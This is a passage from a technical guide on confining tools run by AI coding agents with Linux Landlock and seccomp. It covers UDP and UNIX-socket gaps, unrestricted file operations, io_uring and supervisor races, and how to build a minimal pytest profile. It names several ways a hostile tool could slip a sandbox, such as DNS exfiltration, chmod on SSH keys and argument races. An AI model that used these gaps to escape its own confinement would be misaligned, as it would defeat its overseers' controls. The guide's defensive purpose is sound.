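Port rules can also be too strict. Many test suites start a web server on port 0, which tells the kernel to pick a free port, and then connect to the server. A `BIND_TCP` rule for port 0 allows the server to start, but the connection needs a `CONNECT_TCP` rule for the port the kernel picked, and the launcher can't know which port that will be. The developer can give the server a fixed port. Otherwise, the launcher can leave `CONNECT_TCP` unhandled and run the tests in a network namespace with no route to the outside.

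### UDP before and after ABI 10

The Linux 7.0 kernel documentation lists Landlock network rights for TCP only. On that kernel, a profile that refuses every TCP connection still lets a tool send the project's source code to any server that accepts UDP. UDP sends packets without opening a connection first. DNS lookups use it, as does QUIC, the protocol under HTTP/3.

Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.2-rc1*, submitted the missing UDP rights in June. Earlier descriptions saying Landlock cannot restrict UDP are out of date, but they remain correct for Linux 7.1 and earlier.

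`CONNECT_SEND_UDP` controls the remote port. It has to cover sending as well as connecting, because a program can put a new destination on every datagram. `BIND_UDP` controls the local port. Most programs never choose a local port, so the kernel assigns a temporary one when they send their first datagram, and Landlock treats this as binding to port 0. Ordinary name lookups therefore need three rules:

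| Right | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `CONNECT_SEND_UDP` | 53 | Send the query |
| `BIND_UDP` | 0 | Let the kernel assign a local port |
| `CONNECT_TCP` | 53 | Make the lookups that use TCP |

If the launcher handles both UDP rights but omits the rule for port 0, DNS lookups over UDP fail even though port 53 is open. A developer might then stop handling UDP altogether, which would open every UDP port.

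Even with the right rules, allowing DNS lookups lets a program send data out, because it can put the data in the name it looks up and DNS servers will forward the query to whoever runs that domain. Landlock cannot distinguish such a query from an ordinary one. A tool that doesn't need the network should have no rule for port 53.

Landlock's network rights cover only TCP and UDP. Current kernels do not apply the TCP rights to less common protocols such as SCTP and MPTCP. A launcher that must cut off the network completely also needs a seccomp filter that blocks the creation of sockets for those protocols, or an empty network namespace.

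### Local services behind UNIX sockets

Developers' machines run many services that accept requests through UNIX sockets. An SSH agent, for example, holds the developer's private keys and signs with them. On a kernel without ABI 9, a profile can stop the tests from reading the key file but cannot stop them from using the key through the SSH agent. The Docker daemon poses a similar risk because a program that can send it commands can usually start a container with access to the whole disk.

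Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.1-rc1*, added the `RESOLVE_UNIX` right for pathname sockets. It works like the other filesystem rights, so a launcher can refuse connections to these sockets by default and allow a single socket with a rule. A ruleset restricts abstract sockets and signals with on-off settings called scopes, and Salaün says rules cannot make exceptions to them. If a tool needs one abstract socket outside the sandbox, the launcher has to leave all of them open.

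These restrictions apply only to connections that leave the domain. A test can still connect to a server it started and stop its own child processes.

### File operations that remain unrestricted

Even with ABI 12, Landlock cannot restrict several operations on files. The October 2026 documentation lists the same operations as the 7.0 edition. Ordinary user permissions still apply, but they offer little protection when the tool runs under the developer's account.

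| Operation | What a tool can do outside its profile | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| `stat` | See whether a file exists, how large it is, who owns it and when it last changed | Secrecy |
| `access` | See whether a file exists and whether the user's permissions allow reading or writing it | Secrecy |
| `chdir` | Make any directory the user may enter its current directory, and so confirm that it exists | Secrecy, slightly |
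| `chmod` | Change who may read, write or execute any file the user owns | Both, since it can expose a file or lock its owner out |
| `chown` | Give a file to another group the user belongs to or, as root, to another user | Both |
| `setxattr` | Change extra metadata on a file, including access lists for other users | Both |
| `utime` | Change a file's timestamps | Integrity |
| `flock` | Hold a lock on a file it has open, so that other programs wait | Availability |
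| `fcntl` | Set locks and change settings on a file it has open | Availability |

None of these calls returns a file's contents, but a hostile dependency can still use `stat` to check whether the developer has an SSH key or a cloud credentials file, because both have standard names. It has to guess each name, because listing a directory requires `READ_DIR`.

`chmod` deserves the most attention because a tool can use it to make the SSH key readable by every account on the machine, and the change remains after the tool exits. On a shared build server, another user could then read the key. On a laptop with one user this exposes little, but SSH will refuse to use the key until the developer fixes its permissions. Changed timestamps are less serious, but build programs such as `make` use them to decide what to rebuild, so a tool could cause a build to keep an outdated file.

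`access` can also give misleading results to benign programs. It checks the user's permissions but not the Landlock rules, so it may indicate that a configuration file is readable when the program will fail to open it.

A seccomp filter can block `chmod` only for every path at once, but installers need the call to make scripts executable inside the project. A read-only mount can cover just the directories that need protection, and the kernel refuses changes to permissions, owners, extended attributes and timestamps there. It still allows `stat`, so to prevent that, the launcher has to leave the directory out of the tool's mount namespace.

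Salaün notes that on some filesystems, a tool without the `TRUNCATE` right can still use the system call `fallocate` to shorten a file it has opened for writing.

### Why capability and namespace limits belong together

An ordinary process can create a user namespace, which has its own list of users, without needing any capability. The process then receives every capability inside that namespace. It can't use them to reconfigure the host's network or read root's files, but it can call kernel code that normally only root can reach, such as the code that configures network interfaces. A flaw in that code could compromise the whole machine. no_new_privs does not prevent this, because it covers only privileges that a process gains by executing a program.

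The July 2026 patch series *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, a version of the change that became ABI 12, says that advisories for recent vulnerabilities recommended turning off user namespaces for ordinary users. Turning them off system-wide also disables them for trusted programs, including sandboxes like bubblewrap that depend on them. Container systems use seccomp instead, but a seccomp filter cannot read the memory structure that holds the options for `clone3`, the newest call for creating processes, so these systems have to block the whole call.

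ABI 12 lets a ruleset limit which types of namespace a process may create or join, and which capabilities it may use. Suppose a test suite starts a browser that builds its own sandbox, so the launcher has to allow user namespaces. If the ruleset limits only namespaces, every process in the test run can use all capabilities inside a new user namespace. Limiting only capabilities still lets any of these processes create user namespaces, because the kernel requires no capability for that.

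When both limits apply, an operation must pass both. Salaün's example allows user namespaces and `CAP_SYS_CHROOT`, the capability to change a process's root directory. The tool can create a user namespace and change its root directory there, but it can't create a network namespace, because that would require rules for both network namespaces and `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` permits so many other operations that granting it for one feature is unwise. Most test runners and formatters need neither namespaces nor capabilities, so their launcher can handle both and add no rules.

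The new limits also cover later additions to the kernel, which the file and network rights do not. If a future kernel introduces another capability, an existing ruleset that handles capabilities will deny it.

### Fixes that the ABI version does not show

The ABI version increases when Landlock gains a feature. Bug fixes can reach older kernels through ordinary updates, so two machines with the same ABI version may behave differently. The kernel provides a second query that lists some of these fixes as errata (documented corrections). According to the Landlock project's May 2025 news, all stable kernels with Landlock now support this query.

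The result is a bitmask with one bit per erratum. Erratum 3 uses the third bit, which has the value 4, so a result of 7 (1 + 2 + 4) means the kernel has the fixes for errata 1 to 3.

Erratum 3 concerns the flaw that let files gain rights through directories moved out of a bind mount. The flaw dates back to ABI 1, so a kernel with a much higher ABI version may still have it. A developer whose sandbox relies on bind mounts can use the errata query to find machines that need an update.

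The other errata mostly affect compatibility. Before erratum 1, the TCP rights also blocked protocols such as SCTP. Before erratum 2, a process whose threads belonged to different domains could not always send signals between them. OverlayFS marks a deleted file with a whiteout. Since erratum 4, creating a whiteout requires the right to create regular files instead of the right to create character devices, so a profile for a container tool may need to change.

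The errata do not cover every fix. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock fix for v7.2-rc4*, corrects Landlock's support for TCP Fast Open, which lets a program send data while it is still opening a connection. This fix is not among the four errata in the October documentation, so a launcher cannot use either query to check whether a kernel has it. The administrator has to check the kernel's exact release or the distribution's patch list.

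## Restricting system calls with seccomp

Landlock controls what a tool may do with files, ports and some other kernel objects, but not which system calls it may make. A test run that can't open the SSH key can still use `bpf`, which loads small programs into the kernel, and many other system calls that few tests need. Each call runs kernel code that may contain a flaw, so a tool's profile also includes a seccomp filter, which the kernel runs at the start of every system call.

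The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering is meant to reduce the kernel code a program can reach, while other mechanisms, such as a security module, decide access to particular files. Wang and Zheng follow this division in Sandlock, whose default filter mainly covers calls that have no Landlock equivalent. Brandt and colleagues use seccomp to block UDP sockets and `mount`, and recommend blocking `bpf` as well.

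### What the filter receives

A seccomp filter is a short program in the instruction set of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), whose original purpose was to select network packets. The kernel gives the filter a read-only record containing the system call number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six argument values. The filter returns an action, such as allowing or refusing the call.

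Some arguments are plain numbers, which the filter can compare. Others are pointers, which are addresses in the tool's memory where the kernel finds the data.

| Call | Arguments the filter receives | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` | Address family, socket type, protocol | Nothing, because all three are numbers |
| `connect` | Descriptor number, a pointer, a length | The destination address and port |
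| `openat` | Directory descriptor, a pointer, flags, permissions for a new file | The path |

Seccomp's BPF filters can't follow pointers, so they can't check the path passed to a system call. Even if they could, the check would be unsafe, because a second thread could replace the path after the filter approved it and before the kernel read it. Landlock avoids this problem by checking the file the kernel has found.

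Newer system calls tend to put more of their arguments in memory, which a seccomp filter cannot read. `openat2`, for example, moves the flags of `openat` into a structure in memory. A filter that checks those flags to block opening files for writing must therefore block `openat2` completely.

### Return actions and stacked filters

This table lists the actions in order of precedence, highest first.

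| Action | Effect | Use in a tool's profile |
|---|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | The call does not run, and the whole process ends | Calls that no legitimate tool makes |
| `KILL_THREAD` | The call does not run, and only the calling thread ends | Rarely suitable, because the remaining threads may be left in an inconsistent state |
| `TRAP` | The call does not run, and the thread receives a signal | Programs that handle refusals themselves |
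| `ERRNO` | The call does not run, and the tool receives an error code | Ordinary refusals |
| `USER_NOTIF` | The call waits for a supervising process | Decisions that need more information |
| `TRACE` | The call waits for an attached tracer, such as a debugger | Debugging and older sandboxes |
| `LOG` | The kernel logs the call and runs it | Finding out which calls a tool needs |
| `ALLOW` | The call runs | Everything else |

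`ERRNO` suits most agent tools because the tool can report the failure, and the model can then try something else. The filter can return `EPERM`, which means that the operation isn't permitted, or `ENOSYS`, which means that the kernel doesn't have the call. Many programs respond to `ENOSYS` by trying an older call. For example, returning `ENOSYS` for `clone3` makes glibc, the standard C library, fall back to `clone`, whose options a filter can check.

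If a process has several filters, the kernel runs all of them and applies the action with the highest precedence. Suppose the session filter allows `socket` and the test runner's filter refuses it with `ERRNO`. The kernel refuses the call, even if the tests install a third filter that allows everything. As with Landlock layers, adding a filter can't restore access. Seccomp's stacking limit is looser than Landlock's 16 layers. One filter may have 4,096 instructions, and all the filters on a thread may have 32,768 in total, including a small overhead for each filter.

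### Installing a filter

An unprivileged process must set `no_new_privs` before it installs a filter, for the same reason as with Landlock. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* gives the example of a filter that makes `setuid` return success without running it, so a program that calls `setuid` to drop root privileges keeps them without detecting the failure.

Child processes inherit the filter, and it stays in force when `execve` starts a new program. The launcher installs the filter before starting the tool, so the filter has to allow `execve`. Sandlock applies Landlock first and seccomp second. This order is easier for a filter that allows only listed calls, because otherwise the list would have to include Landlock's own system calls.

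A launcher with several threads can use the `TSYNC` flag to apply a filter to all of them at once. If the filter can't be applied to one thread, the kernel attaches it to none of them and returns that thread's ID, a positive number. A launcher that checks only for -1, which most system calls return on failure, would miss the error and start the tool without the filter.

The kernel documentation and the manual page differ on whether the kernel checks a system call that a tracer changes after the filter has run. According to the kernel documentation, it does not, so a process that can use `ptrace` could get around the filter. According to the manual page, this only affects kernels before 4.8, which are all too old for Landlock. Blocking `ptrace` prevents this bypass in either case, and is an option for any tool that isn't a debugger.

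### Checking the architecture

System call numbers depend on the calling convention, and one machine may support several. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, number 41 is `socket` for a 64-bit program but `dup`, which copies a file descriptor, for a 32-bit program. A filter that blocks 41 without checking the architecture would break 32-bit programs and still let them create sockets. The kernel documentation calls omitting this check the biggest pitfall in using seccomp.

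A third convention, x32, makes the check slightly harder because it has the same architecture value as ordinary 64-bit programs and differs only in one bit of the call number. A filter that refuses specific call numbers must also refuse those numbers with that bit set, or refuse every number that has it. Libraries such as libseccomp generate filters from a list of call names, and the manual page suggests using one instead of writing the instructions by hand.

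### Allowlists and denylists

A seccomp filter can either allow only listed system calls (an allowlist) or block only listed ones (a denylist). The manual page strongly recommends allowlists because a denylist needs an update whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call or option.

Denylists can also miss a forbidden value when a program combines it with a flag. For example, a filter might block UDP by refusing any socket whose type equals `SOCK_DGRAM`. Programs often add a flag to the type so that the socket closes when a new program starts. The combined number no longer equals `SOCK_DGRAM`, so the filter allows the socket. The filter has to remove the flags before comparing.

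Ordinary updates can break allowlists. Programs usually make system calls through library functions, which may use a different call from the one their name suggests. In glibc, `fork` uses `clone`, and since version 2.26 `open` has used `openat`. A tool whose allowlist contained `open` but not `openat` would have stopped working after that update. A denylist that refused only `open` would have stopped blocking programs that open files through glibc's `open` function, without producing an error.

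The same program can need different system calls on different machines. Linux usually lets programs read the clock without entering the kernel, so the filter never runs. On some hardware, reading the clock requires a real system call, and an allowlist that omits it breaks the program. The kernel documentation recommends switching to a slower clock source during tests to expose the problem.

Agent sandboxes mostly use denylists because they have to run programs that the sandbox's developers have never seen. Sandlock blocks a set of calls and allows the rest, as does zerobox, a third-party package whose filter evidently derives from the one in OpenAI's Codex. A narrow allowlist is practical for a fixed program such as a formatter, but programs run from a general-purpose shell would constantly need calls that the list omits. For a shell, a broad allowlist like Docker's default filter is a reasonable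 compromise. Docker's filter permits most calls that ordinary programs use, and it blocks calls introduced by future kernels until somebody adds them to the list.

### io_uring

io_uring shows how a denylist can miss an entire interface. It lets a program put requests, such as opening a file or connecting a socket, into a queue in memory that it shares with the kernel. The kernel carries them out and puts the results in a second queue. The program needs system calls to set up the queues and, usually, to tell the kernel that requests are waiting, but it doesn't make a separate `openat` or `connect` call for each request. A filter that refuses `connect` therefore never runs for a connection made through io_uring.

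*fix(linux-sandbox): block io_uring syscalls in no-network seccomp policy* (viyatb-oai, February 2026) added the three io_uring calls to Codex's denylist. The filter already refused `connect` and internet sockets, but io_uring provided a second way to request the same operations.

Landlock is less exposed to this because it checks access when the kernel accesses the file or socket, whichever interface the request came through. Brandt and colleagues expect Landlock to handle io_uring but did not test it, and they advise blocking io_uring anyway because few scientific programs need it. The same advice suits most agent tools. Programs that can use io_uring can generally fall back on an ordinary method, but developers should test this for each tool.

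Codex's denylist grew again in April 2026, when viyatb-oai's *fix(network-proxy): harden linux proxy bridge helpers* added `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev`, which read and write another process's memory. Codex runs long-lived helper processes inside the sandbox to carry approved traffic to a proxy. Before this change, another process under the same user account might have been able to inspect or alter a helper's memory instead of sending requests through it.

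### A filter for internet sockets

Suppose the test runner needs no network access, but its tests use UNIX sockets to communicate with their own child processes. The filter below is for a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine. The kernel reads it from top to bottom and stops at the first line that applies.

```
load the architecture
    not x86-64                              -> KILL_PROCESS
load the call number
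    0x40000000 or higher (x32)              -> ERRNO(ENOSYS)
    io_uring_setup, _enter or _register     -> ERRNO(EPERM)
    anything except socket                  -> ALLOW
load the lower 32 bits of argument 0 (the address family)
    AF_UNIX                                 -> ALLOW
    anything else                           -> ERRNO(EPERM)
```

The filter receives all 64 bits of the first argument to `socket` but checks only the lower 32, because the kernel ignores the rest. If it compared all 64 bits with a list of forbidden families, a program could avoid a match by setting any of the upper bits. Permitting one family and refusing all others is also safer than forbidding only the internet families, because it blocks any family that a later kernel adds.

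| Request from the tests | Result |
|---|---|
| Create a TCP socket to reach `pypi.org` | Refused |
| Create a UDP socket for a DNS lookup | Refused |
| Start a web server on `127.0.0.1` | Refused, because local TCP uses the same address family |
| Create a UNIX socket | Allowed |
| Create a connected pair of UNIX sockets | Allowed, because this uses a separate call, `socketpair` |
| Write to an internet socket that was open before the tests started | Allowed, because `write` is not on the list |
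| Run a 32-bit program | The kernel kills it at its first system call |

This closes the UDP gap on kernels older than Landlock ABI 10. It also covers SCTP and MPTCP, which use the same internet address families. Blocking local web servers will be a problem for many test suites. A filter can't make an exception for these servers, because a program chooses the address only after it has created the socket. Those suites need a network namespace instead.

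If the filter permits UNIX sockets, the tests may be able to connect to local services. On a kernel with ABI 9, Landlock can restrict these connections by socket file. On older kernels, the filter can refuse `connect`. zerobox refuses it for every address family when it runs without a network, which keeps a tool away from the developer's SSH agent but would also prevent the tests from using a local database through its socket file.

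### Why Codex allowed `sendmsg` and `recvmsg`

Codex's filter used to block more socket calls. In August 2025, Thompson reported in *Fix AF_UNIX, sockpair, recvfrom in linux sandbox* that `cargo clippy`, a checker for Rust code, failed inside Codex because the filter blocked it first from creating a pair of UNIX sockets and then from calling `recvfrom` on one. Thompson allowed both calls. He reasoned that `recvfrom` should be harmless if the tool couldn't open new sockets, but added that somebody should check whether the tool could inherit open ones.

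In *fix*, Bolin (2025) made a similar change on 9 December 2025, allowing `sendmsg` and `recvmsg`, which send and receive messages on a socket and can also pass open file descriptors between processes. Blocking these calls had stopped one of Codex's own components, a tool server that runs shell commands, from working on Linux with a read-only sandbox.

Bolin believes the original refusal was too cautious, since `send` and `recv` offer similar capabilities, so allowing the other pair grants nothing new. His sentence is unclear about whether `send` was allowed at the time, and zerobox's later copy of the filter still refuses `sendto`, the system call behind `send`. His conclusion is still mostly right, because a process can send data on a connected socket with `write`, which no practical filter could refuse.

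His second, more general argument is that the right defence is to keep a dangerous descriptor away from the tool rather than refuse the calls that might use it. If the host program leaves an internet connection open, refusing `sendmsg` doesn't protect it, and if no such connection exists, `sendmsg` has nothing to send on. Closing unwanted descriptors deals with every such call at once. But the sandbox then depends on the launcher closing all of them, which is the inheritance question Thompson raised in August.

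Blocking `connect` doesn't stop a tool from sending messages to a local service that uses a datagram socket, because the tool can specify the recipient's address in `sendmsg`. Closing inherited descriptors doesn't help, because the tool can create the UNIX socket itself. The seccomp filter can't check the recipient because it can't read the memory that holds the address. Landlock's access right for pathname UNIX sockets covers this case on kernels with ABI 9.

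### Finding out which calls a tool needs

A developer who wants an allowlist can run the tool and record its calls, or analyse its program code without running it.

It is simpler to record the system calls a tool makes. The tracing program `strace` prints each call as a process makes it. Alternatively, a filter can return `LOG` for every call that isn't yet on the list. The tool then keeps working while the kernel logs the missing calls, so the developer doesn't have to discover them one failure at a time. The kernel writes these entries only if its `actions_logged` setting includes `log`.

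A recording contains only the system calls made during that run. The manual page warns that a filter can cause bugs in rarely used code, and that tests may not find them. For example, an error handler might need a call that no successful test run makes. The problem is worse for an agent because the code changes during the session, so a test written in the afternoon may need a call that the morning's recording doesn't contain.

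Static analysis looks for instructions in a program and its libraries that make system calls, and works out which system call numbers they can use. It then follows calls between functions to exclude code that the program can't reach. Several tools automate this. Confine (2020) does it for container images, after monitoring a container's startup to find which programs it runs. Sysfilter (2020) analyses compiled programs, and Chestnut (2021) works either during compilation or on the compiled program.

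If the analysis misses nothing, the three sets of calls are related as follows:

```
calls in the recording  ⊆  calls the tool needs  ⊆  calls found by analysis
```

Recording a tool's system calls is likely to produce a list that breaks the tool, while analyzing its code is likely to produce one that permits too much. A developer has to consider individually each call that appears only in the second list.

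For `pytest`, the analysis would not rule out many system calls. The Python interpreter contains code for a large share of Linux's system calls because Python offers them to scripts, and the analysis can't determine which ones the tests will use. Tests may also load compiled extension modules or start other programs, which need separate analysis. The method suits a formatter written in C or Rust much better. For an interpreter or a shell, a broad allowlist, with a recording to check that nothing common breaks, usually takes less work and gives a similar result. Working out the file rules is a separate task, because a list of calls doesn't contain the paths.

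### Asking a supervisor to decide

Some decisions need information that a filter can't read. If a package installer may connect to `pypi.org` but nowhere else, something has to look at the destination address. Seccomp's user notification passes such calls to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox:

1. The filter returns `USER_NOTIF`, and the kernel pauses the thread that made the call.
2. The supervisor receives the call number and arguments through a special file descriptor.
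3. The supervisor can read the tool's memory to find the data that a pointer refers to.
4. The supervisor sends back a result or an error, or tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

Letting a system call continue after the supervisor has inspected it is unsafe for access decisions, because it allows a race between check and use. Suppose the supervisor reads the address for a `connect` call, finds that it belongs to `pypi.org` and lets the call continue. The kernel then reads the address from the tool's memory again. If another thread in the tool has changed it in the meantime, the kernel connects to an address that the supervisor never checked.

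The Linux man page *seccomp_unotify(2)* states that seccomp's user-space notification mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another security mechanism would still block it after a harmful change to its arguments. The kernel documentation is less strict and recommends that supervisors copy all arguments into their own memory before deciding.

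Sandlock avoids continuing such calls. For `connect`, its supervisor obtains a duplicate of the tool's socket and copies the address once. It checks that copy and uses it to make the connection itself. The tool receives the result on its own socket. Changing the original address has no effect because the kernel never reads it again. The supervisor also confirms around each read that the paused call still exists, because the process may have exited and Linux may have given its ID to an unrelated one.

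This doesn't work for `execve`, because the supervisor can't replace another process's program on its behalf. If the host program is set to inspect the arguments of an `execve` call, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could change the memory holding them before it lets the call continue. If it can't freeze them, it refuses the call. Sandlock leaves file paths to Landlock and doesn't inspect them this way.

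The method for `connect` removes the cause of the manual page's warning. The `execve` method is more fragile because it depends on finding every process that shares the memory. Wang and Zheng ran ten tests on Sandlock, covering file access, connections, separation between stages and resource limits, and all ten gave the intended result. None involved a thread changing an argument while Sandlock was checking it, so the tests don't show whether Sandlock handles the race correctly.

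If the supervisor crashes, the calls that depend on it fail with `ENOSYS`. The tool doesn't gain access, but a program may respond to the error by trying an older version of the call, so the filter should treat both versions the same way. A thread can have only one filter with a supervisor, so a container program can't install its own inside Sandlock. The tool can also hide a call from the supervisor by installing another filter that refuses it, because `ERRNO` takes precedence over `USER_NOTIF`. The call still doesn't run, but it will be missing from the supervisor's log.

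Wang and Zheng measured the delay added by Sandlock's supervisor by sending 256-byte messages back and forth between two programs. The median round trip took 20 microseconds without a sandbox and 55 with the supervisor handling each message. The 99th percentile rose from 33 to 114 microseconds. Docker's median was 19 microseconds, since its connections stay in the kernel once open. Sandlock adds no such delay if the profile restricts only TCP ports, because Landlock then enforces the rule without the supervisor.

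The extra 35 microseconds are negligible for a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. They could matter for a test suite that exchanges many small messages with a local database, although even 10,000 round trips would add only about a third of a second. The supervisor also slows process creation. Sandlock's fast method for creating worker processes took about 530 milliseconds to create 1,000, mostly because the supervisor has to register each one before it runs. Turning off the callback that inspects calls raised the rate of process creation by about 30 per cent.

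## Deriving a minimal profile for one tool

A tool's documentation rarely lists every file the tool opens. It won't mention the dynamic loader's cache, for example, or the file that lists the machine's processor cores. A developer who wants minimal file rules therefore has to watch the tool at work. A recording only shows what the tool did, though, and some of that may be unnecessary, so the developer also has to compare each access with what the tool is for. The procedure has seven steps:

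1. Write down what the tool is for, including the files it should leave behind.
2. Record representative runs, including all child processes.
3. Group the opened paths into directories.
4. Separate reading, editing, creating, deleting and executing.
5. Replace paths in the home directory with a private scratch directory.
6. Enforce the draft profile and repeat the runs.
7. Read the denials, and add a right only if the tool's purpose requires it.

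The developer repeats the last two steps until the runs succeed. It helps to write down the purpose before looking at a recording, because almost any access looks necessary once a working tool has made it.

### Recording the test runner

For the Python project in the earlier examples, the tool's purpose might be "run the tests on the current source and produce a report of the results". This does not require access to the internet or the developer's home directory, or changes to the source.

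`strace` can record the run without administrator rights. Its `-f` option follows child processes, which matters because tests often start other programs. The Linux manual page *strace(1)* gives the example of a shell that appends output to a file with `>>xyzzy`. The trace shows an `open` call with the flags `O_WRONLY`, `O_APPEND` and `O_CREAT`, so the shell needs `WRITE_FILE`, and also `MAKE_REG` if the file doesn't exist yet. Programs often pass `O_CREAT` for files that already exist, so the flag alone doesn't prove that a tool needs to create files.

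During an unrestricted recording, the tests have full access to the developer's files. The source code of nono 0.62.0 still contains a `learn` command that works this way, after warning that the traced program will have full access to the system. nono's developers deprecated it in version 0.50.1 in favour of `nono run`, which keeps the program in its sandbox, reports denials and offers to update the profile. This is safer but can take many attempts, because a program may stop at the first denial, before it tries to access anything else it needs. A developer can avoid both problems by recording in a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the project and fake credentials in the usual places, so that the tests behave as they would on the developer's own machine.

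The runs should cover the ordinary successful case, a failing test, an empty cache and a single selected test. The trace data below is invented for illustration and uses Debian paths.

| Path | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `/usr/bin/python3.13` and the dynamic loader | The launcher started them | Allow |
| `/usr/lib/python3.13` | Python read 600 of the 2,400 files | Allow reading |
| `/home/dev/project` | Python read the source, the tests and the dependencies in `.venv` | Allow reading |
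| `__pycache__` directories in the project | Python saved compiled code | Move to scratch |
| `.pytest_cache` in the project | `pytest` saved the list of failed tests | Move to scratch |
| `report.xml` in the project | `pytest` overwrote the report | Move to scratch |
| `/tmp/pytest-of-dev` | Tests created, edited and deleted temporary files | Move to scratch |
| `/home/dev/.netrc` | An HTTP library looked for passwords | Provide an empty home directory |
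| `/usr/bin/git` | A plugin ran it to label the report with a version | Refuse, and pass the version in an environment variable |

### Turning accesses into rules

The earlier examples used `WRITE` for every kind of change. A minimal profile needs finer groups: `EDIT` for changing and truncating files, `CREATE` for making regular files and directories, and `DELETE` for removing them. `EDIT` keeps `WRITE_FILE` and `TRUNCATE` together, as Salaün recommends.

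A Landlock rule on a directory also covers its subdirectories, so one rule cannot grant access to only the files directly inside it. For example, `/usr/lib/python3.13` contains both single-file modules and packages with their own directories. A developer must either write a rule for each single-file module or grant access to the whole directory.

Most of the writes in the trace don't have to happen in the project. The launcher can create `/tmp/pytest-run` before each run and redirect them with a few settings:

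```
HOME=/tmp/pytest-run/home
TMPDIR=/tmp/pytest-run
PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX=/tmp/pytest-run/pycache

python3 -m pytest -o cache_dir=/tmp/pytest-run/cache \
                  --junitxml=/tmp/pytest-run/report.xml
```

The whole project can now be read-only, which also protects `.git` without the workarounds described earlier. However, Python has to recompile the tests on every run, and `pytest` can't save the list of failed tests for the next run.

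With `HOME` set to an empty directory, a program that looks for its settings finds no file and usually falls back on its defaults. If Landlock blocked an existing file instead, the program would be more likely to stop with an error. A few programs, including OpenSSH, ignore `HOME` and look up the home directory in the system's user database. Landlock still protects the files from these programs, so changing `HOME` is for compatibility rather than security.

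`pytest` also has a `--basetemp` option that sets the temporary directory, but pointing it at `/tmp/pytest-run` would fail because `pytest` deletes any existing directory at that path and recreates it. The profile doesn't let `pytest` delete anything directly in `/tmp`. Even if it did, the new directory would have a new inode, and the rule for the old directory wouldn't apply to it.

### Reading the denials

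Kernels with ABI 7 or later can record Landlock's denials in the audit log. Salaün explains that by default the kernel logs denials only for programs that sandbox themselves, not for other programs they start. A launcher always starts another program, so while the developer is working on the profile, it has to set the flag `LANDLOCK_RESTRICT_SELF_LOG_NEW_EXEC_ON` for the log to include denials from the tests.

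Each audit record gives the path and the missing rights. In an example from Salaün, a sandboxed shell tries to write to `/etc/passwd`. The kernel first logs a denial for `/dev/tty`, the terminal, which the shell opened although it isn't in the command, and then one for `/etc/passwd`. A developer who allowed every denied path would give the shell access to both.

Linux 7.3 added trace events, which Salaün submitted in August 2026. They record denials regardless of the logging flags and can also show which rules matched a request. Audit logs and trace events both require elevated privileges because they cover every sandbox on the machine. A developer without those privileges can run the launcher under `strace` and look for permission errors, although these don't identify the missing right. A few denials appear in neither the audit log nor the trace events because the kernel deliberately doesn't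 report some checks that only test whether a program has a permission.

Suppose the draft profile produces three denials:

- Python can't read `/etc/python3.13/sitecustomize.py`. Debian puts a symbolic link to this file in Python's library directory, and Landlock checks the file that the link leads to. Python reads the file whenever it starts, so the developer adds the right.
- `pytest` can't create a symbolic link to its newest temporary directory. It carries on without the link, so the developer adds nothing.
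- A test can't update the expected output stored in `tests/snapshots`. The stated purpose is to run the tests, not to change what they expect, so the developer leaves the denial in place and gives snapshot updates a profile of their own.

Some denials look like other faults. Python's import system treats a directory it isn't allowed to list as empty, so if the profile lacks `READ_DIR` on a library directory, the import fails with a missing-module error. An agent that sees this error may try to reinstall the module.

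Tools that suggest additions save time but make it easy to accept too much. When nono's `learn` command finds new paths for an existing profile, pressing Enter accepts them, unless the changes would override one of nono's policies, in which case it rejects them. A hostile test can open any path, so a request for a path is no evidence that the tool should have access to it.

### The finished profile

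The profile handles every Landlock right that the kernel supports. The paths are illustrative, and the profile assumes Linux 7.3.

| Resource | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/dev/project` | `READ` | Contains the source, the tests and the installed dependencies |
| `/usr/bin/python3.13` | `READ_FILE`, `EXEC` | Runs the tests |
| The dynamic loader, a file in `/usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu` | `EXEC` | Linux starts it to load Python's shared libraries |
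| `/usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu` | `READ` | Contains the shared libraries |
| `/usr/lib/python3.13` | `READ` | Contains the standard library |
| `/etc/python3.13` | `READ` | Contains the start-up file that Debian links to |
| `/etc/ld.so.cache` | `READ_FILE` | Tells the loader where the libraries are |
| `/usr/share/zoneinfo` | `READ` | Date tests need time zones |
| `/sys/devices/system/cpu/online` | `READ_FILE` | Parallel tests count the processor cores |
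| `/dev/null` | `READ_FILE`, `EDIT` | Programs use it to discard output |
| `/tmp/pytest-run` | `READ`, `EDIT`, `CREATE`, `DELETE`, `REFER` | Holds temporary files, caches, the report and the empty home directory; tests move files between its subdirectories |
| TCP and UDP ports | None | The tests use fake versions of remote services |
| UNIX sockets and signals | Only within the sandbox | Tests communicate with and stop their own child processes, not the developer's services |
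| Capabilities and namespaces | Not available to Landlock before ABI 12 | The system-call policy refuses new namespaces instead |
| System calls | A broad allowlist based on Docker's default filter, without `ptrace`, `io_uring` or access to other processes' memory | Python and its extensions use too many calls for a narrow list |
| Sockets | Only UNIX sockets | Also blocks internet protocols that Landlock doesn't cover |
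| Environment variables | A short list chosen by the launcher | The developer's own variables may contain API keys |
| Open descriptors | Pipes for standard input, output and error | Any other open file would bypass the file rules |

The tests have no right to create symbolic links, even in their scratch directory. After the run, the launcher reads `report.xml` with the developer's full permissions. If a test could replace the report with a link to the SSH key, the launcher might read the key and pass it to the model. If a project's tests need symbolic links, its launcher can grant the right as long as it does not follow links when it collects the report.

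The `EXEC` rules protect less than the file rules. They stop ordinary attempts to start other programs, but Python can still run any Python code it can read. The profile can limit that code only by restricting the files, sockets and system calls available to it.

### Search tools, editors and package installers

The same procedure gives quite different profiles for other tools. These are also illustrative and leave out the loader, shared libraries and `/dev/null`.

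| | Search tool | File editor | Package installer |
|---|---|---|---|
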